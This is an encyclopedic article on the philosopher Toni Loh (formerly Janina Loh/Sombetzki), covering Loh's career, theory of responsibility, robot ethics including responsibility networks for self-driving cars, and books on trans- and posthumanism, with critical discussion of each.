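# Toni Loh (published as Janina Loh and Janina Sombetzki): career and work in the ethics of technology

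## Career in outline and the doctorate on responsibility

Toni Loh is a German philosopher who works on responsibility, robot ethics, critical posthumanism and feminist philosophy of technology. Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and treat robots, and who is responsible for what robots do. Critical posthumanism is a critique of the humanist picture of "the human" and the oppositions behind it, such as that between nature and culture. Loh came to both fields from the older question of what it means to hold somebody responsible.

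Loh was born Janina Sombetzki and published the doctoral thesis and articles up to 2016 under that name. The later books on posthumanism and robot ethics appeared under the name Janina Loh. *About Toni Loh*, a speaker's page from the Cologne philosophy festival phil.cologne, gives the present name and dates the current professorship to October 2024. *Curriculum Vitae* (Loh, 2020) gives the dates for the posts in Berlin and Kiel and the move to Vienna. *Janina Loh*, a biography from the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe (ZKM), dates the end of the Vienna post to 2021, and *Prof. Dr Toni Loh*, a staff page from Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg (H-BRS), dates the start at Stiftung Liebenau to September of that year.

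| Dates | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 – April 2013 | Humboldt University of Berlin | Student, doctoral candidate, then postdoctoral fellow |
| April 2013 – March 2016 | Kiel University | Postdoctoral teaching and research posts in practical philosophy |
| April 2016 – 2021 | University of Vienna | Postdoctoral university assistant in philosophy of technology and media |
| From September 2021 | Stiftung Liebenau, a foundation in Meckenbeuren on Lake Constance | Ethicist in the foundation's ethics unit |
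| Since October 2024 | Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg | Professor of applied ethics, especially ethics and transformation |

### Berlin and the thesis

Loh took a bachelor's degree in philosophy and German linguistics at Humboldt University, then began a master's in philosophy there in October 2007, for which the faculty awarded a prize in July 2009. That September Loh began a doctorate under the philosophers Volker Gerhardt and Rahel Jaeggi. From September 2010 to September 2012 Loh held a fellowship in a research training group on constitutional law beyond the state, based in the university's law department and financed by the German Research Foundation. The group sponsored a stay at the New School for Social Research in New York, where Loh worked with the philosopher Nancy Fraser from 3 January to 30 June 2011 (Loh 2017, *Curriculum Vitae*). In April 2012 Loh organised a workshop at the law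 department with Jürgen Habermas on his essay about the constitution of Europe. Loh defended the dissertation on 15 February 2013.

Springer VS published the thesis in November 2013, with a 2014 copyright date, as Sombetzki's *Verantwortung als Begriff, Fähigkeit, Aufgabe* ("Responsibility as Concept, Capacity, Task"). Its fourteen chapters are divided into three parts, on responsibility as a concept, a capacity and a task. The first analyses the structure of responsibility. The second deals with "child, person and community", or how someone becomes able to bear responsibility and with whom. The third puts responsibility into context. The parts correspond to the last three terms of Loh's working title, "The Triad of Responsibility: Structure – Intersubjectivity – Contextualization".

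Loh later summarized the theory in two articles, *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2017) and, in English, *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), with page references to the book. The account here is based on those summaries, which cover the concept and the capacities in detail but the task only briefly. Loh describes the task as having two parts. People have to work out who is responsible for what in situations nobody can grasp as a whole, and they have to cope with the discouraging sense of having lost control over their own actions.

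### The minimal definition

Loh starts from the history of the word. The adjective "responsible" appeared in France in the thirteenth century and in Germany in the seventeenth, but writers began to use the term systematically only in the nineteenth. Loh connects this late date with the industrial revolution. The concepts of duty and guilt work well enough when one person does something to another, but they fall short when an action passes through so many people and offices that no participant can see where it ends. Loh sees responsibility as a tool for bringing order to such cases.

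Loh draws a "minimal definition" of responsibility with three components from how the word is used. First, to be responsible is to be answerable, or in the German phrase *Rede und Antwort stehen*, to give an account of oneself when asked. Second, responsibility is normative, not only causal. People who say that the rain is responsible for the wet street mean that it caused the wetness, and they expect no explanation from it. When they say that one person is responsible for another's death, they attach expectations and demands to the statement. Third, calling someone responsible credits them with certain abilities, such as judgement and reflection.

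The history of a word does not prove what the concept ought to contain, but Loh claims only that the definition is the smallest common denominator of all talk of responsibility. A rival theory could add to it without contradicting it.

### Five elements and a stolen book

If responsibility means answering, it has five elements. A bearer answers for a matter, before an authority entitled to judge the answer, towards an addressee whom the matter concerns, and according to normative standards. In Loh's example from the English article, someone who stole a book answers for the theft before a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code.

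Removing the example's elements one at a time, which Loh does not do, shows what each is for. Suppose the book vanishes from a shared flat, and the flatmates agree that "someone should take responsibility". If they name no bearer, nobody has to speak. Loh distinguishes individual from collective bearers. Naming the whole flat as a collective bearer helps only a little, because the flatmates must still settle whether each of them bears all, part or none of the responsibility.

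A flatmate who says "I'm responsible for the book" could be confessing to something they did last week or promising to look after the book from now on, so two people can agree on the sentence but understand it differently. Loh makes the same point with "Humans are responsible for climate change", which can refer to the past actions that produced the present climate or to an obligation to steer the climate towards a better state. We therefore need to specify whether what someone is responsible for lies in the past or the future, and what actions it involves. Loh holds that responsibility for living beings, things (such as a pair of glasses one has promised to collect for one's father), events and actions always comes down to responsibility for actions and their consequences. Parents' responsibility for a child, for example, is responsibility for the child's well-being, which they promote through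 their actions. People can usually tell what they are responsible for from their social roles, some of which are sharply defined and some not.

In a criminal case the authority is the court. Without it, the owner would have to weigh the thief's excuses alone, as both injured party and judge. Authorities may be external, like a court, or internal, like conscience. Loh also distinguishes public from private authorities. An authority is public when the people involved recognise it, regardless of media attention. This recognition puts pressure on the bearer of responsibility and may give the authority power to impose sanctions. People can recognise an authority without agreeing with its verdict, as long as they accept that the law or the ruling came about legitimately. The same person can be both kinds of authority. A judge of Germany's Federal Court of Justice is a public authority in the courtroom,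 but a private one when friends ask the judge to settle a quarrel because they trust the impartiality that belongs to the role.

The owner of the book is the addressee. If the owner had thrown the book away, the person who took it would have nothing to answer for. Loh therefore treats the addressee as the "why" of a responsibility, the reason anyone raises the question of responsibility.

The last element is the standards by which an act is judged. The flatmate committed theft under the criminal code. Between friends the same act may be taking a liberty, and among people who borrow everything from each other it may not be wrong at all. Unless the owner and the flatmate agree on standards, they can accept every fact and still not know whether the flatmate did anything wrong. Standards also determine whether someone's responsibility is criminal, moral, political or economic. "You must not kill"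 is a moral principle, a religious commandment or a law, depending on who says it and where.

Speakers can benefit from being vague about these places. In *Verantwortung oder Pflicht?*, Valentin Beck (2015) discusses three abuses of the word "responsibility", which Beck labels indeterminism, amoralism and interactionism, and concludes that they are general rhetorical strategies of concealment. A list of elements helps listeners counter such talk by showing them what to ask next.

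### What a bearer must be able to do

Loh sorts the conditions for bearing responsibility into three groups. First, a bearer must be able to communicate, because answering is an act of communication. Loh prefers this to the more common requirement of speech, since a person who cannot speak can still give an account. Second, a bearer must be able to act, which includes knowledge of consequences, awareness of the context and its history, a sense of oneself as one person over time, and some influence on what happens. Third, a bearer needs judgement, which includes reflection and rationality. Loh also places promising, trust and reliability in this group, because people can rely on one another only if they commit themselves to reasons and stick to them. The authority needs the same capacities as the bearer, since a judge, for example, must be able to follow a thief's explanation.

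Loh does not include free will in the list of conditions for responsibility. Loh reports that most writers on responsibility consider freedom a necessary condition, but argues that it is at most a presupposition of the capacity to act, which already includes the kinds of self-determination that matter when people hold someone to account. This keeps the theory out of the dispute over determinism, though perhaps not entirely. A philosopher who believes that determinism deprives people of control will ask what "influence" means, and the short accounts in the articles do not settle that.

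All these capacities come in degrees and develop over years, so responsibility comes in degrees too. If a ten-year-old took the book, knowing that it belonged to someone else but with little idea of what its loss would mean, the child could be partly responsible under the theory. Loh leaves the status of children open in the articles, but Loh's book has a passage on how people learn responsibility.

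That development ends with the autonomous person, whose first full responsibility is for themselves. To examine this self-responsibility, Loh turned to Hannah Arendt. Sombetzki (2014) notes in the abstract of *Selbstverantwortung als doppelte Daseinsverantwortung bei Hannah Arendt* that Arendt dealt with responsibility all her life but never set out a theory of it. The chapter therefore interprets scattered passages and defines Arendt's terms. In the next chapter, Loh builds on this work to develop Loh's own concept of self-responsibility as a "double responsibility for existence".

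### Two objections

Philosophers disagree about how many elements the responsibility relation has. Loh credits the sociologist Alfred Schütz with the first explicit count, which included two elements, the matter and the authority. Later authors counted three, four, six or seven. The addressee is the element most often missing. Some writers consider it superfluous, and others treat it as part of the authority. Loh argued against both views, and the works cited for them predate the thesis, so they are not reviews of it.

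Loh replies that the addressee supplies the reason for the responsibility, which no authority can do, and needs none of the capacities required of a bearer or an authority. Someone can therefore be responsible towards an infant, a landscape or a value. This is a convincing reply to those who merge addressee and authority, since an infant who is the victim of a crime cannot try the case. It is a weaker reply to those who find the addressee superfluous, because Loh also lets the violated norm count, in a wider sense, as an addressee of the theft, and norms are already one of the five elements.

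Bayertz and Beck (2015) lend Loh support, even though the "classical model" of responsibility they describe in *Soziale Verantwortung* has at least four elements (object, subject, norms and authority) and no separate addressee. They also explain why the model lost its dominance in the nineteenth century. When a steam boiler exploded, investigators often could not trace the accident to one act, because nobody had intended or foreseen it and a whole crew had run the machine. Legislators responded with liability that does not depend on fault. Bayertz and Beck add that the people harmed had become chance victims, possibly far away, who no longer faced an identifiable culprit. This further difficulty concerns the addressees of responsibility and is hard to describe without a term for them.

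Loh accepts the other objection, which concerns the theory's foundations. Responsibility contains no norms of its own and depends on norms from elsewhere, a dependence Loh calls "parasitic", borrowing Kurt Bayertz's word. Justifying those norms requires appealing to further norms. In the German article Loh calls the result a circle and finds it already in self-responsibility, where the standards for judging a life come from the person who lives it. In the English article Loh calls it an infinite regress. Either problem leaves the theory unable to explain why the flatmates should respect property, though it can help them identify what they have left unsaid.

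### Kiel and the *Handbuch Verantwortung*

In April 2013 Loh moved to Kiel to work under the practical philosopher Ludger Heidbrink, first in a temporary teaching post and from January 2014 as a postdoctoral assistant. Loh sat on the faculty's equality committee and organised a new master's programme in the practical philosophy of economy and environment, which began in the winter of 2015/16.

The main scholarly product of the collaboration was the *Handbuch Verantwortung*, a reference work on responsibility that Loh edited with Heidbrink and Claus Langbehn. The preprint of Bayertz and Beck's chapter announces the volume for 2015 and names the third editor as Sombetzki. Springer published it in April 2017 under the name Loh, who had by then been in Vienna for a year. The handbook covers much more than the thesis. Bayertz and Beck trace the concept through the nineteenth and early twentieth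 centuries, and Rauen covers ethical responsibility. In *Verantwortung, Rationalität und Urteil*, Williams (2017) examines the philosophical grounds for tying responsibility to the capacities to reason and to judge. Williams observes that much of the literature gives rationality a special rank among the capacities that make individuals responsible. In Loh's scheme, rationality is one component of judgement, alongside trust and promising.

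Loh's own interests were shifting by then. In November 2015 they gave a talk on how interactions between humans and machines complicate the classical concept of responsibility. Two months later they discussed with school pupils a plan for a habilitation on the contrast between human and machine. A habilitation is the second major thesis that traditionally leads to a professorship in German-speaking countries.

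## Robot ethics at the University of Vienna

In April 2016 Loh became a postdoctoral university assistant in Vienna under Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of media and technology who had written on moral standing as a matter of relations between beings. That November Loh organised a workshop on relational ethics for plants and robots. In 2017 Loh held a workshop in Berlin on transparency in AI with Christian Djeffal, Joanna Bryson and Stefan Ullrich, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. Loh then helped to organise Robophilosophy 2018, a conference in Vienna on robots in politics and public space. With Florian Saurwein of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, Loh also led a project, dated 2019 to 2021, on how media reports on algorithms, robotics and AI present risk and responsibility. Loh lists all of these in the curriculum vitae of December 2020.

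Loh's main book of these years, *Roboterethik* (2019), is an introduction to robot ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* names it among five "excellent introductions" to its subject. The open-access paper *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* covers much of the same material in English. In *Robot ethics* (2020), an interview with the Austrian domain registry nic.at, Loh reported receiving more than 200 requests a year for talks, panels and interviews.

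### Why technology is never neutral

Loh opens the book by arguing that, contrary to a common intuition, technology is not neutral. Technology is a product of human action. Intention separates action from instinct or mere behaviour, and people who form an intention choose between alternatives for reasons. Their values therefore enter whatever they make, whether they notice or not.

In the interview, Loh gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner by the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel. It stops when it recognises an object that looks like a ladybird, but it does not stop for spiders. Somebody decided that ladybirds were worth stopping for and spiders were not. The design of an ordinary robot vacuum also reflects a decision, which is that neither animal matters.

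Loh also mentions the many assistant robots with female voices, which fit the argument less well. Bendel meant to spare the ladybirds, but a company may choose a female voice because customers liked it in a trial, without intending anything about women. Loh needs a further premise to cover that case, that habits and market preferences also carry values. This premise is plausible but does not follow from the definition of an action.

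### Three fields

Loh's definition of a robot extends one by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. A robot is an electromechanical machine with its own body, at least one processor, sensors that gather information about the world and effectors that turn signals into movement. It acts autonomously, or at least seems to, and it can physically affect its surroundings. Chatbots and remote-controlled drones do not count as robots under this definition. Loh concedes that terms such as "autonomy" and "embodiment" need explanation and that the definition leaves many borderline cases.

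Robot ethics has traditionally asked whether robots can be moral agents, beings that act morally and are responsible for what they do, and whether they can be moral patients, beings that deserve moral consideration. In *Roboterethik*, a 2017 magazine article with the same title as the later book, Loh counted only these two fields. By 2019 Loh had added a third, the inclusive approaches, which drop the strict line between human subjects and everything else. The book discusses all three fields twice, once for moral status and once for responsibility.

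### Robots as moral agents

The argument for artificial moral agents that Loh discusses most is in Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009). Wallach and Allen hold that moral agency comes in degrees, depending on autonomy and sensitivity to values. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a little of both, but its designers and users fully control it, so its morality is only "operational". A machine with "functional" morality can assess and respond to a moral problem. Wallach and Allen's example is MedEthEx, an expert system for medical ethics.

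Wallach and Allen's approach is one of functional equivalence. A machine has to behave as if it had the relevant ability, and this behaviour has to play the same part in moral judgement as the ability does, but the machine doesn't have to understand anything. In the second part of *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, published in the technology-law journal InTeR in 2018, Loh points out that people already reason this way about each other, since we assume that other people have reason and free will although nobody can prove it.

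Loh's objection concerns how far the equivalence reaches. It rests on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between four kinds of autonomy:

- Personal autonomy is the ability to form one's own values and ultimate ends.
- Moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's own moral principles.
- Rational autonomy is acting on the weightiest reasons.
- Agential autonomy is behaviour that counts as genuine action because outside factors do not fully determine it.

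Loh grants machines rational and agential autonomy in a functional sense, because an algorithm can represent the weighing of reasons and a machine can change its internal states without an outside stimulus. Loh thinks only humans will have personal and moral autonomy for the foreseeable future.

This matters for responsibility because a machine with rational autonomy could report which reason weighed most, but a questioner would have to ask the people who set the weights why that reason should weigh so much. Communication and judgement, the other capacities Loh requires of a bearer of responsibility, are also rudimentary in the machines Loh examines.

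| System | What it can do | Loh's verdict | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kismet, a robot head | Babbles, moves its ears, eyes and lips, reacts to voices | Operational | An infant or an animal |
| Cog, a humanoid robot | Found by trial and error that a toy car rolls only when pushed from the front or back | Weakly functional, or strongly operational | A very young child |
| Self-driving car | Communicates and judges at least as well as Cog, but does not learn | Operational | An infant or an animal |

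Loh also tries to draw these distinctions by type of algorithm. Given the same input, a deterministic algorithm always follows the same steps to the same output. A determined algorithm reaches the same output but may vary the steps, and a non-determined one may vary the output too. Loh places machines that run mainly on deterministic algorithms close to hammers, those with determined algorithms in the operational class, and those with non-determined algorithms in the functional class. This classification assumes that learning requires non-determined algorithms.

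This scheme is the weakest part of the account. A program that simulates dice is non-determined but does not learn, and some programs learn from data by a fully deterministic procedure. Kismet does not fit the scheme either, because the 2019 paper calls it operational but describes its results as deterministic, which should put it in the same category as the hammer. Loh's comparison of capacities does not depend on the scheme and is more convincing without it.

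In the 2017 article, Loh also discusses how engineers might give a robot morals. They can program rules from the top down, but Loh sees a dilemma, because an abstract principle such as Kant's categorical imperative may give the machine nothing definite to do, while more concrete rules are more likely to conflict. In a bottom-up approach, a robot would learn moral behaviour by trial and error or imitation, much as children do, which requires a body and experience. Hybrid designs fix a framework of basic values and let the robot adapt to its users within it. Loh considers this the right design for a household robot that cooks, gardens and gives foot massages, since it needs far more latitude than one that only lays the table.

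Loh concludes that no existing robot can bear responsibility, but that a very complex machine might one day relate to its makers as an almost grown-up child does to its parents. Its share of responsibility would then partly excuse them, though never completely. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots cannot have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. The two positions differ on whether it matters where an agent's reasons come from. Loh's 2017 article calls programming a "hard" form of education and education a very "soft" form of programming, and on that view an engineered origin does not rule out responsibility.

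In 2017 Loh wrote that self-driving systems cannot learn, and in 2019 that machine learning worked only where little or nothing morally important was at stake. In March 2020 Loh told nic.at that robots could not yet act morally, because nobody could simulate judgement well enough. AI agents in 2026 converse fluently and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so Loh's examples are out of date. The objection still holds, because finishing a long task does not show that a system can reflect on its principles or choose its own ends. Agents that exist only as software are also not robots by Loh's definition.

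### Robots as moral patients

Loh holds that today's robots could be moral patients but not moral agents, a far smaller group, and that people can owe them a certain kind of treatment even if they feel nothing. The legal scholar Kate Darling, for instance, wants rights for social robots, such as those in care work. Darling adapts Kant's argument that cruelty to animals coarsens the people who commit it. The argument does not depend on what robots experience, but for the same reason it supports protecting them only indirectly, as a way to protect human character.

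In this field, humans keep all the responsibility, which Loh divides into two layers. Users personalise a robot's behaviour, while manufacturers, sellers or the law decide which values users cannot change. If a care robot hurts a patient, we can therefore ask separately who chose the settings and who set the limits on them.

How much a robot matters depends on the theory of value. Under anthropocentrism, only humans have value for their own sake. Pathocentrism extends this value to every being that can suffer, and biocentrism to everything alive. Loh proposes adding "mathenocentrism", from the Greek for learning, which would extend it to creatures that can learn. Robots that cannot learn would have only a high instrumental value. Loh does not explain why learning should matter in this way. It is much harder to say what goes wrong for Cog if someone switches it off halfway through its experiments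 with the toy car than to say what goes wrong for an animal in pain.

Loh's main objection to both traditional fields is that they take "the" human being as the normal case and assign moral status according to properties, a procedure Loh calls essentialist. We often cannot check whether a being has the property in question, and racists and sexists use the same procedure when they deny some people a property that supposedly makes others superior. Mathenocentrism is open to the same objection, since it also sorts beings by a single property.

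Defenders of the traditional fields can reply that a sexist's argument fails because it rests on falsehoods about women or on morally irrelevant properties, and that rejecting it doesn't require giving up properties altogether as a basis for moral status. Pathocentrists used the same form of argument to extend moral consideration to animals.

### Inclusive approaches

Inclusive approaches locate agency in what happens between beings. Loh's model case comes from the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson. Two people want to kill someone, and one chases the victim into the street, where a car runs the victim over. They could not have committed the murder this way without the car, so Hanson attributes the deed to an "extended agency" made up of the people and the car. The car has no moral responsibility by itself.

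Loh welcomes the idea but finds Hanson inconsistent. Hanson insists that an extended agency must include a human, because only humans supply the will that intentions need. This again makes responsibility depend on a property of individuals, which is the assumption Hanson set out to remove. Loh prefers the more thorough view of Donna Haraway, one of the critical posthumanists Loh wrote about elsewhere. In Haraway's view, responsibility arises only in interaction, and no single being has it as an attribute.

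Loh adds that individuals may still be called responsible for what they do and that circumstances do not excuse everything. The two statements are hard to combine. If the pair in Hanson's example deserve punishment and the car does not, something about the pair must explain the difference, which Hanson said was the will. Loh can say that a judge should consider the whole situation, but most defenders of individual responsibility would agree. Loh also records their complaint that inclusive thinkers blur useful concepts. Loh asks for a critical awareness of the harm that particular versions of the distinction between subjects and objects do, but does not want to abolish the distinction in general.

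### Who answers for a self-driving car?

If no robot can fully answer for what it does, someone else must. Loh proposes a responsibility network, in which many parties share responsibility for one matter in different roles, each to the extent that they have the necessary capacities. Some theorists instead hold "the system" responsible, which Loh dismisses as an empty phrase that doesn't help identify who should act. Loh took the network concept from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser at the suggestion of the philosopher Wulf Loh. Toni and Wulf Loh first used it in their chapter *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems* (2017).

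Road traffic is Loh's standard example. Drivers, owners, sellers, programmers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the wider public all take part in it, and none of them can answer for traffic as a whole. Loh therefore divides it into smaller matters, such as keeping road users safe, making travel quick and efficient, designing streets and preparing learners for the moral side of driving. Each has its own bearers of responsibility, authorities, addressees and standards, and one party can hold several positions. People can answer for the car, and perhaps to it, although Loh gives no example of the latter. The car cannot be a bearer, because a better qualified human is always available.

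The 2017 article applies this to an emergency. Children jump in front of a self-driving car, which calculates that it cannot brake in time. If it stays in its lane, it will probably kill or badly injure the children. If it swerves into oncoming traffic or through a bridge railing and down a slope, it will kill at least the driver. A human driver would react by reflex, but the car can follow a rule, so somebody has to choose the rule beforehand.

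Loh rejects a rule that minimises total harm. A car following this rule might always hit the motorcyclist with a helmet to spare the one without, which would give riders who knew about it a reason not to wear one. Loh also cites the philosopher John Taurek, who argued that suffering does not add up across people, since each loss matters because of what it means to the person who suffers it. In Loh's view, the manufacturer may not install a standard reaction either, because that would infringe the driver's autonomy.

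The driver should therefore decide in advance. Loh imagines a moral profile, perhaps based on a questionnaire, that the car reads from an electronic key or a phone. The manufacturer is responsible for safe and faultless operation, while the driver, even one who never touches the wheel, is responsible for the moral choices that traffic law leaves open. Programmers need ethical training so that they can foresee these situations and build an interface that reliably records their customers' convictions.

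According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, the joint chapter treats car and driver as a hybrid system whose shared responsibility differs from that of the other parties. The 2017 article makes the car itself responsible for the standard driving parameters, which conflicts with the claim later in the article that a car cannot bear responsibility. The 2019 paper no longer gives the car a share of responsibility.

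By March 2020 Loh had a different answer to the emergency. In the nic.at interview they proposed that a fully autonomous car, in which nobody on board can intervene, should keep to its programmed path no matter who or how many get hurt. Loh argued that dignity gives every human being infinite worth and that infinite values cannot be added, so two people are worth as much as ten. Loh still refused, like Taurek, to add up losses, but dropped the driver's profile and gave every car the kind of standard reaction that the 2017 article had called simply wrong. The change also shifts responsibility for who is put at risk from the driver to whoever wrote or approved the rule. Loh did not explain the change, and doubted that fully autonomous driving would ever arrive.

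### Can everyone in a network escape?

Many ethicists fear "responsibility gaps", cases in which an automated system harms someone and nobody seems responsible. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, connects this fear with the habit of attributing independent agency to such systems. A network of many parties might seem to make the problem worse, since each party can blame the others.

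On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. According to CIGI's *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail?* (2020), the car failed to classify her as an object to avoid, and the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, did not see her. If we ask only who was responsible for the crash, Vasquez can blame the software and the engineers can blame Vasquez. Under Loh's method, we ask instead what each party was responsible for. Vasquez answers for watching the road, the engineers for the classifier, the company for relying on a human monitor as its safeguard, and the authorities for the conditions of the test. Because they answer for different things, one party's failure does not excuse another's.

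Loh's InTeR article includes a footnote with a parallel from German civil law. After an accident, the injured person can first claim damages from the car's keeper. The keeper may then recover the money from the manufacturer, who can in turn claim it from the software maker.

Loh's moral theory has no such rule about who must answer first, and its rule for dividing responsibility is incomplete. For example, a driving instructor in Tempe may have been as capable of judgement and communication as Uber's chief engineer, but had nothing to do with the classifier. The theory can distinguish the two because Loh counts scope of influence among the components of autonomy, but Loh does not specify in the articles how much influence should weigh against the other capacities.

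There is also evidence that people do not spread blame evenly. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made errors before a crash, people put less blame on the machine. They warn that juries may therefore react too weakly to faulty AI components, and suggest that federal law may have to regulate such cars instead. The manufacturer is then the party most likely to escape responsibility within a network, and Loh's moral profile, which assigns the hardest choices to the driver, could make this easier.

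### Answering to human and non-human others

Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, go further and count network responsibility among the "moderate" repairs that do not suffice. They start from Loh's own definition and argue that anyone who understands responsibility as the ability to answer, together with certain capacities in the bearer, has accepted all five elements of the relation. Someone who accepts this cannot then delete the bearer or redefine the capacities whenever a case is difficult. As long as every position in the relation depends on properties, some cases will leave a position empty.

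They therefore propose to begin with the other, who calls for an answer. For Emmanuel Levinas, responsibility starts when I encounter another's "face", which makes a demand on me before I have chosen anything or examined anyone's properties. They take from the sociologist Bruno Latour the idea that this other need not be human. People can represent things that cannot speak and voice concerns on their behalf. Coeckelbergh and Loh are unsure whether machines can be responsible in any sense. They claim only that humans could be answerable to animals, things and hybrid beings.

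This reverses the escape problem, because a follower of Levinas answers "I am" when asked who is responsible, without waiting for the other nineteen parties. That attitude is good for an engineer before a test drive but less useful to a court afterwards. If everyone involved says "I am", the court still has to work out who failed at what, and for that it needs the distinctions of the older theory.

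Critics will also ask which things make demands. Coeckelbergh and Loh raise the example of a rock and reply that people can argue about such cases, but only after the encounter, and that some rocks may never give rise to an encounter. This leaves open what should happen when two people encounter the same machine and only one feels addressed. Coeckelbergh and Loh present the chapter as an exploration, not a defence, and concede that an ethics of face-to-face encounters is hard to scale up to global problems such as climate change and the financial markets, which are among the cases Loh's networks were meant to handle.

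## Books on posthumanism and feminist philosophy of technology

Loh's view that ethics should start from relations owes much to critical posthumanism, which they had covered in a book published a year before *Roboterethik*. *Trans- und Posthumanismus zur Einführung* (2018) is a 221-page book from the Hamburg publisher Junius, and it reached a third edition in 2020. According to H-BRS, it was the first German introduction to trans- and posthumanism. Stefan Herbrechter had published a German introduction to posthumanism alone in 2009, and Loh adopted Herbrechter's label "critical" for one of the three currents in their own book.

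All three have a goal they call "the posthuman", but they mean different things by it. *Trans- und Posthumanismus* (Loh 2018), a workshop handout from while the book was in press, compares them in a table that runs roughly as follows.

| | Transhumanism | Technological posthumanism | Critical posthumanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Improve human beings | Create their successor | Criticise the concept of the human |
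| Role of technology | Means | Mainly an end | A central category to criticise |
| The posthuman | An upgraded "human x.0" | An artificial being | A new understanding of the human |
| Representatives | Nick Bostrom, Max More | Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil | Rosi Braidotti, Karen Barad |

### Transhumanism

Transhumanists regard human evolution as unfinished and want to continue it by technical means. In *Die Propheten der Übersteigerung*, a newspaper essay based on the book, Loh (2018) describes cryonics as a stopgap for people who will die before immortality is available. Technicians freeze the body in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C directly after death, in the hope that somebody will later revive it. Other transhumanist plans include brain implants, genetic changes and drugs against aggression.

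Many transhumanists see themselves as heirs of humanism, and Loh agrees up to a point. Humanists wanted to shape people through education. Transhumanists replace education with technical alteration, but in Loh's view they keep only the form of the humanist ideal and lose its aim, a cultivated love of humanity. They assume that more life, health, beauty or intellect is better. They also regard the body's natural limits as flaws, whereas humanists tended to accept them.

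Loh objects to this wish for control and finds a tension in it. Transhumanists rank the mind above the body, yet they trace the mind back to the brain and hope to improve even people's characters by altering brains and genes. Schwerzmann (2020), in the review *Loh, Janina*, finds this tension interesting and adds that it seems to undercut the self-determination transhumanists celebrate. This criticism applies more clearly to a child whose parents chose its genes than to an adult who chooses a drug to become more patient, because only the adult could call the change self-determination.

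Loh also bases an objection on Arendt's concept of natality, the human capacity to begin something new, which Arendt connects with the fact that people are born. Loh argues that immortals would no longer know how to begin. This is plausible for a society in which nobody dies and hardly anyone is born, but less so for one person who lives for 300 years while others are still being born.

In the newspaper essay, Loh also worries that transhumanism is close to John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, since critics say utilitarians must accept even a racist arrangement if it produces the most happiness overall. But Loh also complains that most transhumanists think about individuals and overlook society. The second criticism weakens the first, because people who take little interest in total happiness are unlikely to sacrifice anyone for it.

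### Technological posthumanism and superintelligence

Technological posthumanists expect progress to accelerate until a superintelligence, an artificial mind far beyond the human one, replaces humanity as the leading species. They call this the singularity. The new beings would settle space and eventually fill the universe with intelligence. Humans might merge with tiny robots and later move their minds onto computers, but in a handout Loh calls such improvements a pleasant side effect of the main project.

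Loh considers this a loose collection of ideas more than a theory. Its proponents adopt the humanist ranking of mind above body and take it further by reducing the human being to a mind and the mind to a pattern of information. Loh accuses them of glorifying technology and treating the body as a defect. Loh also denies that the singularity is a genuine utopia, because it contains no criticism of the present. None of these objections depends on how likely a superintelligence is, so someone could accept them all and still expect or fear one.

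### Critical posthumanism

Critical posthumanists want to overcome the Enlightenment concept of the "universal" human being. They argue that this human being was in practice white, Western and male, and that the concept helped to justify the exclusion of women, colonised peoples and animals. They also question oppositions such as nature and culture, woman and man, and subject and object. They are interested in technology because people usually contrast it with nature, and because it might help to break down that opposition.

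Loh thinks no one can simply leave humanism behind. In *Feministische Ansätze im Trans- und Posthumanismus* (2019), an article for the Bern University magazine genderstudies, Loh describes moving beyond it as repeating old concepts while questioning them, which slowly opens them up. Critical posthumanists learned this method from Michel Foucault and other poststructuralists, but criticize them for looking only at language and only at people.

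Loh says openly that they belong to this school of thought, but their book notes some gaps in it. Braidotti wants to recognise non-human beings as subjects but leaves unclear what this would involve. Latour wants a parliament in which things have representatives but doesn't explain how it would work.

### Uploading a mind

Suppose a clinic scans a dying woman's brain and runs the result on a computer. A transhumanist will ask whether she has survived and whether her new life is better than the old one. A technological posthumanist will see her as a step towards machines that surpass everyone, so the project can succeed even if her upload is soon obsolete. A critical posthumanist will ask why the clinic calls the file "her" and calls the body a container.

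Loh shares that last suspicion, but Schwerzmann thinks the book hardly explains what is wrong with wanting to be rid of the body. The reason Schwerzmann offers is that information exists only in some physical medium. If so, the woman has exchanged her body for a server and is still embodied. This doesn't show that the exchange must fail, because defenders of uploading also expect to need an artificial carrier. To refute them, Loh would have to show that a pattern loses something essential to the person when it changes carriers.

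Sascha Dickel, another reviewer, questions the line between transhumanism and technological posthumanism because they share so many authors and concepts. Uploading is one such concept. Loh's newspaper essay lists it among the transhumanists' strategies, while the handout treats it as a mark of technological posthumanism. Loh answers in the genderstudies article that the two have different aims even where they take the same steps, but concedes that technological posthumanism contains every element of transhumanism. For that reason, More and others count technological posthumanism as part of transhumanism.

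The distinction therefore works better for aims than for people. One test is whether a universe of brilliant machines, with no human beings left in any form, would count as a success, which a transhumanist has to deny.

### Too partisan or too even-handed?

Dickel praises the book's range, clear structure and command of recent debates, and considers it unique in its form. Dickel's smaller criticisms are that the account of cyborgs is half-baked and that the book doesn't explain why endless technical improvement appeals to people in present-day societies. The main complaint is that Loh examines transhumanism and technological posthumanism severely but spares critical posthumanism. The subchapter on criticism of critical posthumanism is about three pages long, and in it Loh reports objections without endorsing or discussing them. Dickel would have liked Loh to challenge Braidotti's vitalism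 and the thin concepts of agency in Latour and Barad.

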